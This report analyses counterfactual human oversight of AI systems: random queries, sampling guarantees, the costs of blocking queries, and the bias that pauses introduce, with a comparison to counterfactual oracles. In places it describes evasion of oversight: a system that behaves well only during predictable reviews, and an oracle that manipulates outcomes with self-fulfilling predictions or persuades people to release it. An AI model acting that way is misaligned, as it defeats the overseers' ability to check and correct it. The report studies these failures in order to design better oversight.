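# Interruption and timing of human queries in counterfactual AI oversight

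## How a system can act on answers it predicts a human would give

Counterfactual oversight keeps an AI system under human judgement without making a human judge everything. The system acts on the answer it predicts its overseer would give, and actually asks the overseer only on rare, randomly chosen occasions, called queries. The overseer is the person or group whose judgement the system ought to follow. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described the scheme in the 2010s in Arbital's *Human in counterfactual loop*, a post from his blog on AI control. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, lists a recommended grant of $50,000 for the project. In his summary, Christiano presents the project as an "intermediate approach" between real human involvement in every decision and no oversight.

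Most later writing about the idea is in blog posts and forum comments. The queries are a problem because they occur at random moments, and a machine that must wait for a person may have to stop in the middle of a task it can't safely leave half done.

### Asking rarely, predicting always

Discussions of autonomous machines for trading assets, running heavy equipment or fighting wars usually focus on how much a person is involved. Under full autonomy, nobody supervises the system. With a human in the loop, the system follows a person's instructions. With a human on the loop, the system runs by itself while a person watches and may override it.

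Full autonomy requires the designers to write down everything they care about, and Christiano expects simple rules to go wrong. A program that buys any asset it expects to be worth more tomorrow may end up holding a frozen asset, or make a purchase that causes legal or ethical trouble. A human in the loop could catch this, but human time is expensive and human answers are slow. People also stop checking carefully. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, from August 2026, reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission prompts, and treats this as a sign that manual review can become habitual. Christiano doesn't discuss a related weakness of overriding, which is that the person has to notice the mistake in time to stop it.

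Christiano's alternative is the human in the counterfactual loop. For example, a warehouse forklift might have to carry a stack of boxes either across a wet patch of floor or round it. The system first flips a biased coin (in practice, a random number generator) that has a small chance of coming up heads, such as Christiano's 0.001%, or one decision in 100,000. Whichever way the coin lands, the system then predicts what the overseer would say about the wet floor if the coin came up heads, and uses the predicted answer as if the overseer had just given it. If the prediction is "go round", the forklift goes round. Only on heads does the system also send the overseer the relevant context and eventually get a real answer, which it can learn from.

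In Christiano's version, the system uses its prediction to steer the forklift even when the coin lands heads and the human is asked. The real answer may arrive long after the boxes have moved, so a query need not delay the work. A blocking query makes the system wait for the answer before it acts, and that delay is a drawback. In a deferred review, the system acts at once on its prediction and the overseer answers the query later from a record. Christiano has described both kinds. Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents* describes a later design in which the system does not carry out any action sent to the human operator for scoring, and instead proposes a new one once the scores are in.

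Christiano describes the scheme without symbols, so this report adds three. Here p is the query probability, the chance that a given decision leads to a query; N is the number of decisions; and L is the response time between a query and the overseer's answer. The expected number of queries is pN. At p = 0.001%, a million decisions produce about ten queries. If the overseer spends two hours on each, answering them takes about twenty hours of human work.

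If a forklift decides in one second, an L of two hours is 7,200 times as long. Christiano counts the long L as a benefit because the overseer can take minutes or hours over something the machine decided in seconds, and can spend part of that time learning the context. He also imagines a "democracy-in-the-loop", in which a whole electorate acts as the overseer.

### Why the prediction assumes heads

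When the coin comes up tails, nobody asks the overseer, so a prediction of what the overseer would have said can't be checked. Christiano avoids this problem by replacing the counterfactual with an ordinary conditional forecast of what the overseer will say given that the coin came up heads. The coin sometimes does come up heads, and the forecast can then be compared with the overseer's actual answer. He adds that any useful predictor must be able to make forecasts of this form.

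The method depends on a coin flip that the system can't predict. Suppose the warehouse stopped using the coin and had the overseer review every decision made on Monday at nine. "Given heads" would then mean "given that it is Monday at nine". The predictor would learn what the overseer says about half-empty aisles at the start of the week, but no reviews would correct its forecasts for the Friday night rush. A system trained to score well on reviewed decisions could also learn to drive carefully during the Monday review and badly the rest of the week, while still getting perfect scores.

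With an unpredictable coin, neither problem can get started. The reason takes one line of probability, which Christiano leaves out. Let s stand for a situation, including everything the system knows when it decides. If the coin is independent of all that, the chance of heads is p in every situation, and Bayes' rule gives

P(s | heads) = P(heads | s) × P(s) / P(heads) = p × P(s) / p = P(s).

The situations the overseer sees therefore have the same distribution as the situations the system meets. This holds at the moment of decision, before heads has affected the world.

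In Christiano's original protocol, the system flips the coin first and then predicts. In his follow-up on Arbital, *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, the random choice comes after the system has made its decision. The two orders are equivalent as long as the predictor cannot see the result of the flip before it commits to a prediction. Flipping afterwards seems safer, because the predictor cannot have access to a result that doesn't exist yet.

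### What random sampling guarantees

The follow-up post compares the scheme with ordinary supervised learning, in which people collect and label examples, train a program on them, and then put it to work. Christiano names two well-known ways this can go wrong. The world may change after people gather the examples, or the examples may contain an accidental regularity. If every wet floor in the training pictures happened to lie under a yellow lamp, the forklift might learn to avoid yellow lamps.

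Engineers already use remedies such as gathering more examples after deployment and making them resemble the real work. Counterfactual oversight takes these remedies to their limit. Its training examples are a random subset of the real work, training never stops, and any decision may become a training example after the system has made it. If the learner can't predict which cases will be chosen, the cases it trains on can't differ noticeably from the cases it meets at work. Christiano, in the Arbital post, regards this as a formal guarantee. A learner that behaves well on the cases the overseer labels must then behave well on the rest.

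Christiano doesn't think most applications need anything so strict. He would be surprised if researchers ever had to use a cryptographically secure random number generator to pick their training cases. He wants to check that an almost perfectly robust solution with fairly low overhead exists at the extreme. This mattered to his own views because he had previously expected that training by humans could only give a very capable system hints and could not help define correct behaviour.

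The strength of the guarantee depends on the number of queries, and the figures are less encouraging than the post suggests. If the overseer finds no fault in n randomly chosen decisions, the usual statistical rule puts the true error rate below roughly 3/n, with 95% confidence. A thousand decisions without a fault lower the limit to 0.3%. But at a query probability of p = 0.001%, the system has to make about 100 million decisions to produce a thousand queries, and an error rate of 0.3% would still allow up to 300,000 mistakes among them. A million decisions produce about ten queries, and finding no fault in ten rules out only error rates above about a quarter.

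Sampling works less well for rare mistakes. The overseer sees each instance of a particular kind of mistake with probability p, so on average it happens 1/p times before the overseer first sees one. At Christiano's example value, that is 100,000 times, which is tolerable if the mistake scuffs a box but not if it crushes a worker. The sampling prevents the system from saving its mistakes for unreviewed decisions, but it doesn't ensure that anyone finds out about a mistake in time. Christiano concedes something similar in the Arbital post on concrete agents, where he discusses attacks on the evaluation procedure itself. He says that people can learn from failures that aren't catastrophic, but that for some problems even a small number of failures is too many.

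Wei Dai (2019), in *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes*, restates the scheme in the terms of his title and lists problems it leaves unsolved. Continued training lets a system adjust when the world changes, but the system may perform very badly while it is adjusting. Training may also produce a model that pursues something other than the objective it was trained on. Matching the training cases to the deployment cases removes only one of the reasons a model might behave differently after deployment.

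### Why somebody must really answer

Christiano partly accepts that a system could drop real answers altogether, given how rare they are. A predictor that could handle more remote hypotheticals might work from an instruction like "predict what Bob would say, if we had trained him to oversee you", without Bob ever taking part. But he prefers to assume, conservatively, that good predictions must be about a real experiment. In the Arbital post on the loop, he gives two reasons why the query probability can't fall to zero.

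One requirement is that the overseer stay in practice, since someone who steps in once a century may have forgotten how to do the job. Christiano calls this a very weak requirement, because it applies to the person and not to each machine. Suppose a warehouse has a thousand forklifts, each making 300 decisions a day. If the probability p that a decision prompts a query is 0.001%, the overseer gets about three queries a day, which is enough to stay in practice, while any single forklift goes nearly a year between queries.

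The other reason to collect real answers is to train the predictor, and how many it needs depends on how capable it is. A sophisticated predictor can use indirect evidence. For example, if it has heard the overseer say "please be careful with those boxes", it can guess how the overseer would judge a plan that involves dropping them, without learning from many examples of dropped boxes. A weak predictor may have to rely on frequent real answers, although many similar machines can share them, so each machine needs fewer of its own. Christiano thinks most systems will fall somewhere in between.

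The sampling guarantee gives another reason, which he doesn't list separately. At p = 0 there is no random sample, so there is no basis for arguing that good behaviour on reviewed decisions carries over to the rest.

### Agents that act on predicted approval

In the forklift example the overseer says what to do, but in Christiano's broader proposal, the approval-directed agent, the overseer rates actions. In Arbital's *Approval directed agents*, an agent called Arthur estimates the rating his overseer, Hugh, would give each available action "if he considered it at length", and takes the action with the highest estimate. Almost all of these ratings are hypothetical, so Hugh can oversee many Arthurs at once while spending little time on it. The concrete version of the proposal ties the ratings to real events in the same way as the counterfactual loop. The system usually just takes its action,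 but with a small probability the action goes for review, and training pushes the system towards actions that would score well *given* a review.

Arthur maximises his expected rating, so his choices depend on how Hugh assigns ratings. In Christiano's example, Arthur thinks a bridge has a 1% chance of collapsing and believes that Hugh knows whether it will. Suppose Hugh gives 1 to whichever action was in fact best and 0 to everything else. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99 and staying off has 0.01, so Arthur drives. Hugh can prevent this by rating the decision on what Arthur knew at the time, or by making the penalty for needless caution tiny compared with the penalty for a collapse. With illustrative ratings of 1 for a safe crossing, 0.995 for staying off and 0 for a collapse, Arthur stays off.

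Ratings also differ from instructions in what the overseer has to see. Wei Dai's version of the scheme requires that the system's output not influence the training label, so that the system can't make its own predictions come true. An overseer who gives instructions can meet this condition without seeing the prediction, but one who rates a proposed action has to see the proposal, which can influence the rating by being persuasive.

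With either kind of answer, a learned imitation of the human does nearly all of the overseeing. Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, thinks an advanced system would need billions or trillions of evaluations of its plans, far more than anyone could hire people to make. He doubts Christiano's methods for training such systems but thinks the idea of approval-direction may be worth saving. One of the two problems he raises for it is what happens when the imitation's answers differ from those the real person would give.

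### How good the predictions are now

When Christiano wrote, the predictor was hypothetical. He said a powerful enough one was not guaranteed, though he was certain that good enough predictors would exist by the time AI was broadly human-level. He argued that if the predictor is strong, any failure of the system comes from either a prediction error or a mistake that real human oversight would also have made. Much therefore depends on how often prediction errors happen.

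Everyday permission decisions closely resemble the judgements he had in mind. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) recruited 205 people to train an imaginary personal assistant. Each participant decided whether the assistant could share particular pieces of data, such as a passport number or a calendar entry, with particular tools. A language model then predicted each person's decisions from their earlier ones, some background facts, and the choices of people with similar histories. It was right on 85.1% of 7,563 decisions, and on 94.4% of the roughly one quarter where it was most confident.

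Participants allowed sharing in 5,244 of the cases, so a program that always guessed "allow" would have been right 69% of the time. Without any record of the person's past decisions, the model was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than that baseline. Adding the person's decisions from one to four scenarios raised its accuracy by 10.8 percentage points. This directly supports Christiano's claim that the predictor needs real answers, and his hope that it might not need many.

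The 85% figure may overstate how well the model predicts people's answers. Wu and colleagues counted only the answers "always share" and "never share", which made up a bit under half of all responses, and left out the cases where people wanted to be asked again, which are presumably harder to predict. Accuracy varied widely between people. The model was right every time for 12.7% of participants, but only 49% of the time, no better than chance, for one with very uneven preferences. The model was also predicting quick answers. Participants took about 18 minutes to complete the whole study of 25 questions, well under a minute each, whereas Christiano wants the system to predict what the overseer would conclude after long thought. The difference shows in cases where participants wrongly believed that a tool needed some piece of information. They shared it 78% of the time, and a perfect predictor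 of their answers would have shared it too.

No predictor can be expected to beat a person's own consistency by much. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) describes a benchmark of 2,058 Americans on which models predict individual answers with an accuracy of about 0.72, or 0.88 relative to how well people reproduce their own answers two weeks later. Together, these numbers imply that people repeat their earlier answers only about 82% of the time. Part of the models' accuracy comes from guessing what most people would say, and models do much worse at tracking what sets one person apart from another. *Can Your AI Twin Meet People for You?* (2026) cites work by Peng and colleagues in which the answers of simulated individuals and their real counterparts had an average correlation of 0.20 across 164 outcomes.

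The most worrying result for counterfactual oversight is that language models barely adjusted their predictions when the situation changed. Christiano had claimed as one advantage that the predicted answer can change with circumstances, without anyone rewriting a rule. *Words or Deeds?* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to this with a repeated game in which 42 people chose to cooperate with or betray a series of artificial partners with different personalities. Eight language models predicted the choices. Working from past decisions, they did fairly well, ranking a randomly picked cooperative round above a randomly picked betrayal 80% of the time. But people cooperated in 70.6% of rounds with the agreeable partner and 54.5% with the extraverted one, while the models, given all the earlier decisions and dialogue, predicted 64.5% and 63.1%. The models had at most 36 billion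 parameters and ran with their reasoning switched off, so stronger ones may well do better.

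## What it costs to stop and wait for an answer

Predictors this unreliable need real answers to correct them, and a coin flip decides when the system queries the overseer. The guarantee in Arbital's post on training data holds only if the coin is independent of all the information the system has, including whether the forklift is standing in its bay or halfway across the wet patch with boxes raised. If the query is blocking, the forklift stays where it is until the overseer answers.

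The interruption problem is that random queries arrive regardless of what the system is doing, sometimes when stopping does harm.

### Where the problem appears in print

Christiano nearly stated this problem in several posts. In his Arbital post on the counterfactual loop, he treats slow human answers as a problem the scheme solves.

In *Implementing our considered judgment*, another post on his blog, Christiano describes a program that predicts what he would answer after a few days of thought, and asks for his real help 1% of the time. He calls the drawback of having to interact with the program "actually quite mild", because prediction can replace most of his involvement. He is referring to the hours he would spend, not to how long the program waits. The program works out its answer to the user's question before Christiano starts on the training question, so it could release that answer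 immediately, but he doesn't say whether it does.

The nearest thing to a blocking query is in *Automated assistants*, where Christiano describes an assistant that carries out spoken commands by predicting how its user would break each one into steps. About 1% of the time, the user has to supply training data before the assistant carries out the command. Someone who asks "Which direction is home?" may first have to demonstrate this by calling up a map, seeing that home is two miles to the north-west and telling the assistant to draw an arrow. In half of these cases the user demonstrates the command they just gave, and in the other half they demonstrate another command supplied by the predictor.

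These requests come only when the user gives a command, before the assistant starts on it. The assistant then makes thousands or millions of smaller decisions without stopping, which is much less disruptive than choosing at random, at every decision, whether to ask. Christiano doesn't discuss urgent commands, but a user who shouts "stop the car" would have the same 1% chance of having to give a lesson first.

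*Synthesizing training data* describes two other limitations of counterfactual oversight. The overseer has to stay available while the system runs, and has to answer often if the system is to respond quickly to changes. Christiano's remedy for the first is to do all the training in the morning and let the system run alone for the rest of the day, which would also remove random stops. In one version, though, a second program checks whether each new observation could have come from the training data, and the system aborts if the program gives a probability above 99% that it couldn't have. Christiano notes that this check would reject anything with a calendar in it, and he spends the rest of the post trying to make such rejections rarer.

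Christiano's lists of difficulties also omit interruption. The project summary that Kumar reproduces lists two difficulties: wrong predictions of the human, and decisions too complex for the human to judge unaided. *Challenges for safe AI from RL*, which covers a related proposal, lists four, and its closest remark is that acquiring information from humans may be a bottleneck. *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* lists 41 posts, so another post may mention interruption in passing. Readers of these posts, though, have to work out the problem and its size from the protocol.

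### How long the average wait is

A single decision avoids a query with probability 1 − p, and N independent decisions all avoid one with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one query is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^N.

At Christiano's example value of p = 0.001%, the chance of at least one query over 100,000 decisions is about 63%. This includes a 37% chance of exactly one query and a 26% chance of two or more.

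Each blocking query costs a wait of L, so the average delay per decision is pL. If the overseer takes an hour, that is 0.00001 × 3,600 seconds, or 0.036 seconds. This sounds negligible, but for a system that makes each decision in 10 milliseconds, it is more than three times as long as the decision itself. In general, a system that takes d seconds per decision needs 1 + pL/d times as long to finish its work. Some examples, all with p = 0.001%:

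| Time per decision | Wait per query | Average delay per decision | Total time, compared with no queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2 hours | 0.072 seconds | 1.07 times |
| 10 milliseconds | 1 hour | 0.036 seconds | 4.6 times |
| 10 milliseconds | about 12 hours | 0.43 seconds | 44 times |

The 12-hour wait comes from Christiano's puzzle *The absentee billionaire*, in which a rich man called Hugh is awake for only ten minutes a day. If Hugh were the overseer, a query sent at a random time would wait nearly 12 hours on average for him to wake up, and almost 24 at worst. Real overseers sleep too, so L has to include both the time until somebody looks at the query and the time they spend thinking about it.

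In *Modeling AI control with humans*, Christiano says he would be happy if an aligned system took 10% longer than an ideal one, or even three times as long, but not if it took 1,000 times as long. By that rough standard, blocking queries slow the forklift with one-second decisions very little. A system with 10-millisecond decisions exceeds the slowdowns he said he would be happy with, even if its overseer always answers within the hour.

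Lowering p shortens the average delay, but the system still has to wait n times to get n real answers. At an hour each, the thousand answers behind the 0.3% limit on errors would take about 42 days of stopped machine time, and a smaller p only spreads that time over more work. If the world is changing, Christiano's point about answering often is a reason to raise p again.

### Why the moment of stopping matters more

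In a run of 100,000 decisions with one query that takes an hour to answer, the average delay is 0.036 seconds per decision, but the whole hour falls on one decision and the other 99,999 involve no wait. At 10 milliseconds per decision, the run takes about 17 minutes without a query and at least 77 minutes with one.

What the hour costs depends on the state of things when the system stops. Write C(s, L) for the cost of waiting for a time L in situation s. The expected cost per decision is then

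p × Σ P(s) × C(s, L),

where the sum runs over all the situations the system meets and P(s) is how often it meets each one. With a fair coin flip at every decision, queries land on dangerous situations exactly as often as the system gets into them. So the same property that makes the reviewed decisions a representative sample also gives the worst moments their full share of interruptions.

If a document editor pauses for an hour between two edits, the file stays the same, and the only harm is that somebody gets it late. Christiano imagines a similar set-up in *Modeling AI control with humans*, where the user can stop simulated people at any time and restart them from a saved copy. Pausing does no harm there because it freezes the surroundings along with the system.

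A trading system can't pause the market while it waits for an answer. Suppose it makes paired trades, buying one stock and selling a similar one so that a general rise or fall in prices cancels out. If a query interrupts it between the purchase and the sale, it holds an unprotected position until the overseer answers. With $1 million in a stock whose price typically moves by 0.5% in an hour, a one-hour wait typically leads to a gain or loss of about $5,000. If prices move at random, a four-hour wait doubles that figure. The average loss may still be close to zero because the price can go either way, but traders make paired trades to avoid this risk.

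For a moving vehicle, most of the harm from waiting comes in the first few seconds. A car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres a second, and it keeps moving when its controller stops making decisions. Cutting L from an hour to a minute would hardly help. Even an overseer who sat waiting for the question couldn't answer it instantly. In *Scalable AI control*, Christiano points out that drivers take hundreds of milliseconds to respond to brake lights even when they expect them. In 300 milliseconds, the car travels about 8 metres.

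A fatal collision involving a self-driving Uber car in March 2018 shows how little time a human can have to respond. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) gives the timings from the accident investigation. The car's software first detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact and spent the next 4.1 seconds misclassifying them, for instance as another vehicle or a bicycle. It predicted a collision 1.5 seconds before impact and warned the driver 0.2 seconds before impact. The driver, who had been looking down, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian. The case is only an analogy, because the driver was there to take over in an emergency, not to answer random queries. But a blocking query sent when the software first detected the pedestrian would have needed an answer within 5.6 seconds, and Christiano wants his overseer to have minutes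 or hours.

Queries in situations like this are rare for any one car but frequent across a large fleet. Suppose a car makes ten decisions a second and spends 2% of its time in situations where a pause is dangerous, such as overtaking. At p = 0.001%, a query occurs about every 2.8 hours of driving, and a dangerous one about every 139 hours. With a thousand such cars on the road, a dangerous query occurs about every eight minutes.

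The car could brake or pull over while it waits for an answer. It would then do so on every query, whether or not the overseer would have wanted it to. Braking hard in the fast lane may well be worse than acting on the predicted answer.

### Questions at the end of a run and in the middle of it

It also matters whether the machine has finished its work when it queries the human. Chiodo and colleagues draw this distinction using oracle machines from the theory of computation. An oracle machine is an ordinary computing machine with an extra tape. At certain points, an outside function, the oracle, replaces the contents of that tape with its answer, and the machine continues. In their model, the human is the oracle, and a question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible outputs.

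This gives them three kinds of human involvement, which they illustrate with a route planner:

- In *trivial monitoring*, the machine asks no real queries and the human can only let it finish or halt it. The planner offers one route, and the driver accepts or rejects it.
- In *endpoint action*, the machine asks exactly one real query and then stops, with the human's answer as its output. The planner offers several routes, and the driver picks one.
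- In *involved interaction*, the machine asks more than one real query, possibly without any limit fixed in advance. The driver helps from the early choices about where and when to travel down to the number of stops.

An endpoint question comes after the machine has finished its work, so a slow answer only delays the result. In an involved interaction, the machine has to leave a job half-finished while it waits, which causes problems for the trading system and the car.

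The model's oracle answers instantly, so the model leaves out any harm caused by waiting. Chiodo and colleagues use this model to argue that setups with more real queries have the greatest potential for safety, partly because each query shows a person what the machine is doing at that point, and they want the law to require at least some such queries. Their argument is reasonable when L is zero, but when L is an hour, every extra query in the middle of a run is another chance to stop in a bad place. They list "insufficient reaction time" and "delayed notification" among the ways human oversight fails, but those are failures to give the person enough time, whereas a blocking query gives the person time by making the machine wait.

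A designer could try moving all the questions to the end, but Chiodo and colleagues show how unwieldy this gets. A route planner with 20 yes-or-no questions would have to prepare a route for every combination of answers and let the driver choose from a list of 2^20, or just over a million. This approach also requires that the machine's work have no effect until it delivers the result, so it wouldn't work for a forklift, which can't carry the boxes along every possible path before asking which one is right.

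Counterfactual oversight doesn't fit this classification well. In Christiano's original version, the answer can't change the decision it concerns, so the question isn't a real query about that decision and the system has no reason to stop. If the system waits and acts on the answer, the question becomes a real query. Nobody can say in advance how many queries there will be, so a long run counts as an involved interaction. Yet at p = 0.001%, more than a third of runs of 100,000 decisions contain no questions.

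### A blocking protocol step by step

Christiano sets out a blocking design in detail in Arbital's *Concrete approval-directed agents*. It has two learning programs, A and B. A proposes actions and B can object to them. For each action, the system goes through these steps:

1. A proposes an action. With 99% probability, the system carries it out and moves on.
2. In the remaining 1% of cases, B decides whether to challenge the proposal. If it doesn't, the system carries out the action and B gets a payoff of 0.
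3. If B does challenge, the system notifies the overseer and asks for a score for both programs.
4. The overseer may call on any number of assistants to help judge the proposal. The assistants follow these same steps, except that none of their actions goes straight through at step 1.
5. The overseer gives A a payoff of +1 or −1 for the quality of the proposal, and B a payoff of +1 or −1 for whether the challenge was appropriate.
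6. The system returns to step 1 without having acted, and A proposes a new action.

The system does nothing between steps 3 and 6, however long the overseer takes. Christiano doesn't name this delay as a problem, but it would count under his own test of success. He wants an approval-directed agent to do any task that people can automate, with little more time or other resources than automating it would otherwise take.

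Step 6 applies even if the overseer approves of the proposal. Christiano's post doesn't explain why, but the delay is one reason. "Turn left now" may be right when A proposes it and wrong an hour later, so the system needs a new proposal for its new situation. The system gains some training data from the wait but makes no progress on the job.

The challenge step makes these stops rarer. If B challenges a share c of the proposals it sees, the overseer is asked about 1% × c of all actions. That is 0.1% of actions if c is one in ten, and Christiano's original 0.001% if c is one in 1,000. B is a program, so consulting it should take very little time. The payoffs also discourage needless challenges, because B gets 0 for staying silent and should challenge only if it thinks the overseer is more likely than not to find the challenge appropriate. As A improves, there should be fewer challenges.

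The saving weakens the sampling guarantee because the overseer sees only the proposals that B picks from a random sample of the system's work. A gets no score on the others, so the cases it learns from may not resemble the rest of its work, and a mistake that B overlooks goes uncorrected.

The assistants have the opposite effect on interruptions. Christiano calls it critical that the overseer use them to look for faults in A's proposal, but B examines every action they take instead of one in a hundred. At the same c, an assistant's action is therefore 100 times as likely to reach the overseer as an ordinary one. Each challenge starts another review, in which the overseer may use more assistants.

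A rough calculation shows how reviews could multiply without limit. Suppose the assistants complete k actions in each review, and B challenges a share c of their proposals. A challenged proposal leads to a new one, which B can challenge again, so each completed action brings c/(1 − c) further reviews on average. One review leads directly to m = kc/(1 − c) others. If m is less than 1, a single challenge to A causes 1/(1 − m) reviews on average, counting the first. If m is 1 or more, the expected number is infinite.

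With 50 assistant actions per review and c = 1%, m is about 0.5, so the overseer has to do two reviews on average before the system can resume. At c = 2%, m is just over 1. In practice, the overseer would presumably use fewer assistants in the later reviews or start approving their actions without checking them. L therefore isn't a fixed property of the person answering, since a more thorough overseer also triggers more reviews.

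In *Automated assistants*, Christiano rules out this kind of chain. When a user asks for help during a demonstration, the assistant never requests more training data. This keeps the interruption to a single session, but the help then relies on predictions that nobody checks, whereas in the concrete protocol B can challenge anything the assistants do.

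## How a pause changes the question the human answers

A blocking query can also produce the wrong answer, even when the overseer judges well. The overseer judges a system that has stopped, and the system then applies the answer to decisions where it hasn't stopped. This fault, which Christiano does not describe in *Human in the counterfactual loop*, follows from combining his protocol with queries that make the system wait.

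### What the system learns and what it needs

Write s for the situation at the moment of decision, a for an action, and R for the score the overseer gives that action. Only queries produce scores, so with enough of them the system learns

E[R | s, a, query],

which is the average score of action a in situation s, given that a query took place. It then relies on this number for every decision. On nearly all of them there is no query, and the number it needs is

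E[R | s, a, no query].

The overseer gives no score when there is no query, so R here means the score they would give the action if the system had never stopped. The two averages are equal if, for a given situation and action, the score does not depend on whether a query took place.

The sampling guarantee doesn't ensure this condition, because it makes queried situations resemble unqueried ones only at the moment the coin lands, and a stop happens afterwards. In a drug trial, doctors likewise give the drug to randomly chosen patients, so treated and untreated patients are alike at the start, and any later difference between them, apart from chance, is the effect of the drug. Someone who used only the treated patients' results to forecast the health of the untreated ones would be wrong by that effect. Random queries similarly ensure that any gap between the two averages, apart from chance,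 comes from the query itself, but they don't make the gap zero.

The gap arises because Christiano's forecast is conditional on the coin landing heads, so it covers everything that heads causes. Heads causes very little in his own protocol, but if the query is blocking, it also makes the AI stop.

The effect of a pause depends on whether the environment changes in the meantime. The document editor's file stays the same during a pause, so the overseer's answer shouldn't change. But prices move while the trading system is paused, and an overseer who finds that half of a paired trade has been unprotected for an hour may sensibly say "sell it and start again". A system that learned this answer would repeatedly buy a stock and sell it straight back, paying trading costs each time and never completing a pair.

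### A car that pulls over when nobody has asked

Suppose a car is travelling at 100 km/h in the middle lane of a clear motorway. It has to choose between carrying on and switching on its hazard lights and pulling over. The coin comes up heads, so the car brakes to a halt in its lane and waits. The overseer sees a stationary car with traffic coming up behind it, and the sensible answer is to switch on the hazard lights and get to the hard shoulder. Some illustrative scores:

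| Action | Score if the car has stopped for a query | Score if the car is still moving |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on in the lane | 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Hazard lights on, pull over | 0.9 | 0.3 |

The system receives scores only from the middle column. At a later decision, the coin comes up tails and the road is clear. The system correctly predicts that an overseer, if asked, would prefer pulling over, so it pulls over. Pulling over deserves a score of 0.3, and carrying on would have deserved 0.95.

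The car's next move would also be odd. A query on the hard shoulder changes very little because the car is already stopped, and the overseer would presumably tell it to rejoin the traffic when there is a gap. The car therefore rejoins, and at its next decision in the lane it predicts "pull over" again.

Improving the predictor doesn't help. If f is the predicted score, its distance from the number the system needs splits into two parts:

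f − E[R | no query] = (f − E[R | query]) + (E[R | query] − E[R | no query]),

with s and a the same throughout. Training can bring the first bracket down to zero. The second bracket is the effect of the stop, which is +0.6 for pulling over and −0.75 for carrying on, however much data the predictor has. A cruder predictor might even drive better, if it failed to notice that queried cars are always stationary and fell back on what people usually say about clear motorways. Accuracy tests wouldn't reveal the fault either, since each test compares a prediction with a score for a stopped car, and on stopped cars the predictor is right.

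Christiano divides failures into prediction errors and mistakes that human oversight would share. The motorway case doesn't fit this division well, because the prediction is accurate and the overseer's answer is sensible. Read literally, the division still covers the case, since a car that waited for a human at every decision would also end up on the hard shoulder. But nobody would send such a car onto a motorway, and the purpose of predicting the answers was to avoid building one.

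### An oracle that earns reward only when nobody reads its answer

A better-known proposal has the same structure, with a deliberate gap. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) uses "oracle" to mean an AI system that can only answer questions. Such a system can still affect the world through its answers. If it predicts that a company will fail, investors who trust it may sell their shares and cause the failure. An oracle rewarded for accuracy would then have a reason to make such predictions. A very capable oracle might also write answers that persuade people to release it.

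Their counterfactual oracle removes the reward for such influence. A user asks about some measurable quantity F, such as a share price in three months' time, and the oracle produces an answer o. What follows depends on a random event E with a small probability, which Armstrong and O'Rourke call an erasure:

- If there is no erasure, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
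- If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. An automated system waits until the true value of F is known and rewards the oracle according to how close it came.

If the oracle's reward on erasure is −(F − o)², its best answer is o = E[F | E], the expected value of F given that nobody reads the answer. An unread answer can't move the share price, so the oracle gains nothing by trying to move it. This relies on Armstrong and O'Rourke's stated assumption that the automated system is impossible to manipulate.

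An answer can't be both shown to the user and used for training. People who read it may act on it, and a reward based on the outcome would then restore the incentive to influence them. Each training example therefore leaves somebody's question unanswered. Erasing answers less often spreads the unanswered questions over more use, but the same amount of training still requires just as many, in the same way that a lower query probability only spreads out the hours of waiting. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, call the process expensive and time-consuming, and add that it gives up chances to learn useful information.

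Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the gap in a small experiment. A simple neural network predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies, which would earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0 if nobody saw the prediction. If people did see it, a company earned 70% of that figure plus 60% of the prediction. For example, if the network predicted 6 for a company that would have earned 6, and people saw the prediction, the company earned 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8. As training went on, the average squared error fell to zero on erased predictions but not on the predictions that people read.

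The remaining error follows from the rules of the experiment. Even a perfectly trained oracle predicts too low by 30% of the hidden-world profit, which gives an average squared error of about 19 if users ask about each company equally often. For the company with a hidden-world profit of 6, a prediction of 10.5 would have come true after people read it, because 4.2 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. More training moves the oracle's prediction towards 6 rather than 10.5.

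For the oracle, this is the intended result. Its designers want predictions about a world its answers don't affect, and they accept that the predictions will be somewhat wrong about the world in which people read them. The car's designers, however, wanted advice for a moving car and got advice for a stationary one only because of how they collected it.

Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, states formally what erasure has to achieve. Let h be the history so far, e the message that an erasure has happened, and o the next observation. For any two predictions p and p′,

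P(o | h, e, p) = P(o | h, e, p′).

Armstrong's condition requires that what happens after an erasure not depend on what the oracle predicted. (Here o is an observation and p a prediction, not the answer and the query probability.) Counterfactual oversight instead requires the score to be independent of the query. The company experiment shows that a design can satisfy Armstrong's condition perfectly and still have a large gap between the worlds with and without the rare event.

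Armstrong also suggests estimating the gap by comparing the oracle's prediction given an erasure with its prediction when no erasure is assumed. The oracle can learn both because the next observation arrives in either case. But under counterfactual oversight, the overseer gives a score only after a query, so the system has no scores for unqueried cases to compare.

### When hiding the answer changes the world

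People who expected an answer and didn't get one may guess, wait, or ask again. Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid putting an erased question to another oracle, because the original oracle might anticipate it. Suppose users in the company experiment turn to a backup oracle after every erasure, read its answer of 6, and so push the profit up to 7.8. Training then rewards the original oracle for saying 7.8, even though nobody read the original oracle's answer. If users instead keep asking the same oracle until they see an answer, training pushes that answer towards 10.5, the self-confirming figure the design was meant to avoid.

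Rubi and Johannes expect users to break this rule in practice, perhaps by rephrasing the question. They also point out that other people's oracles can have the same effect. In their example, OpenAI and DeepMind each ask their own counterfactual oracle about semiconductor prices. Each oracle predicts what would happen if nobody saw its own answer but people still saw the other company's, so the two oracles can converge on a self-fulfilling prediction.

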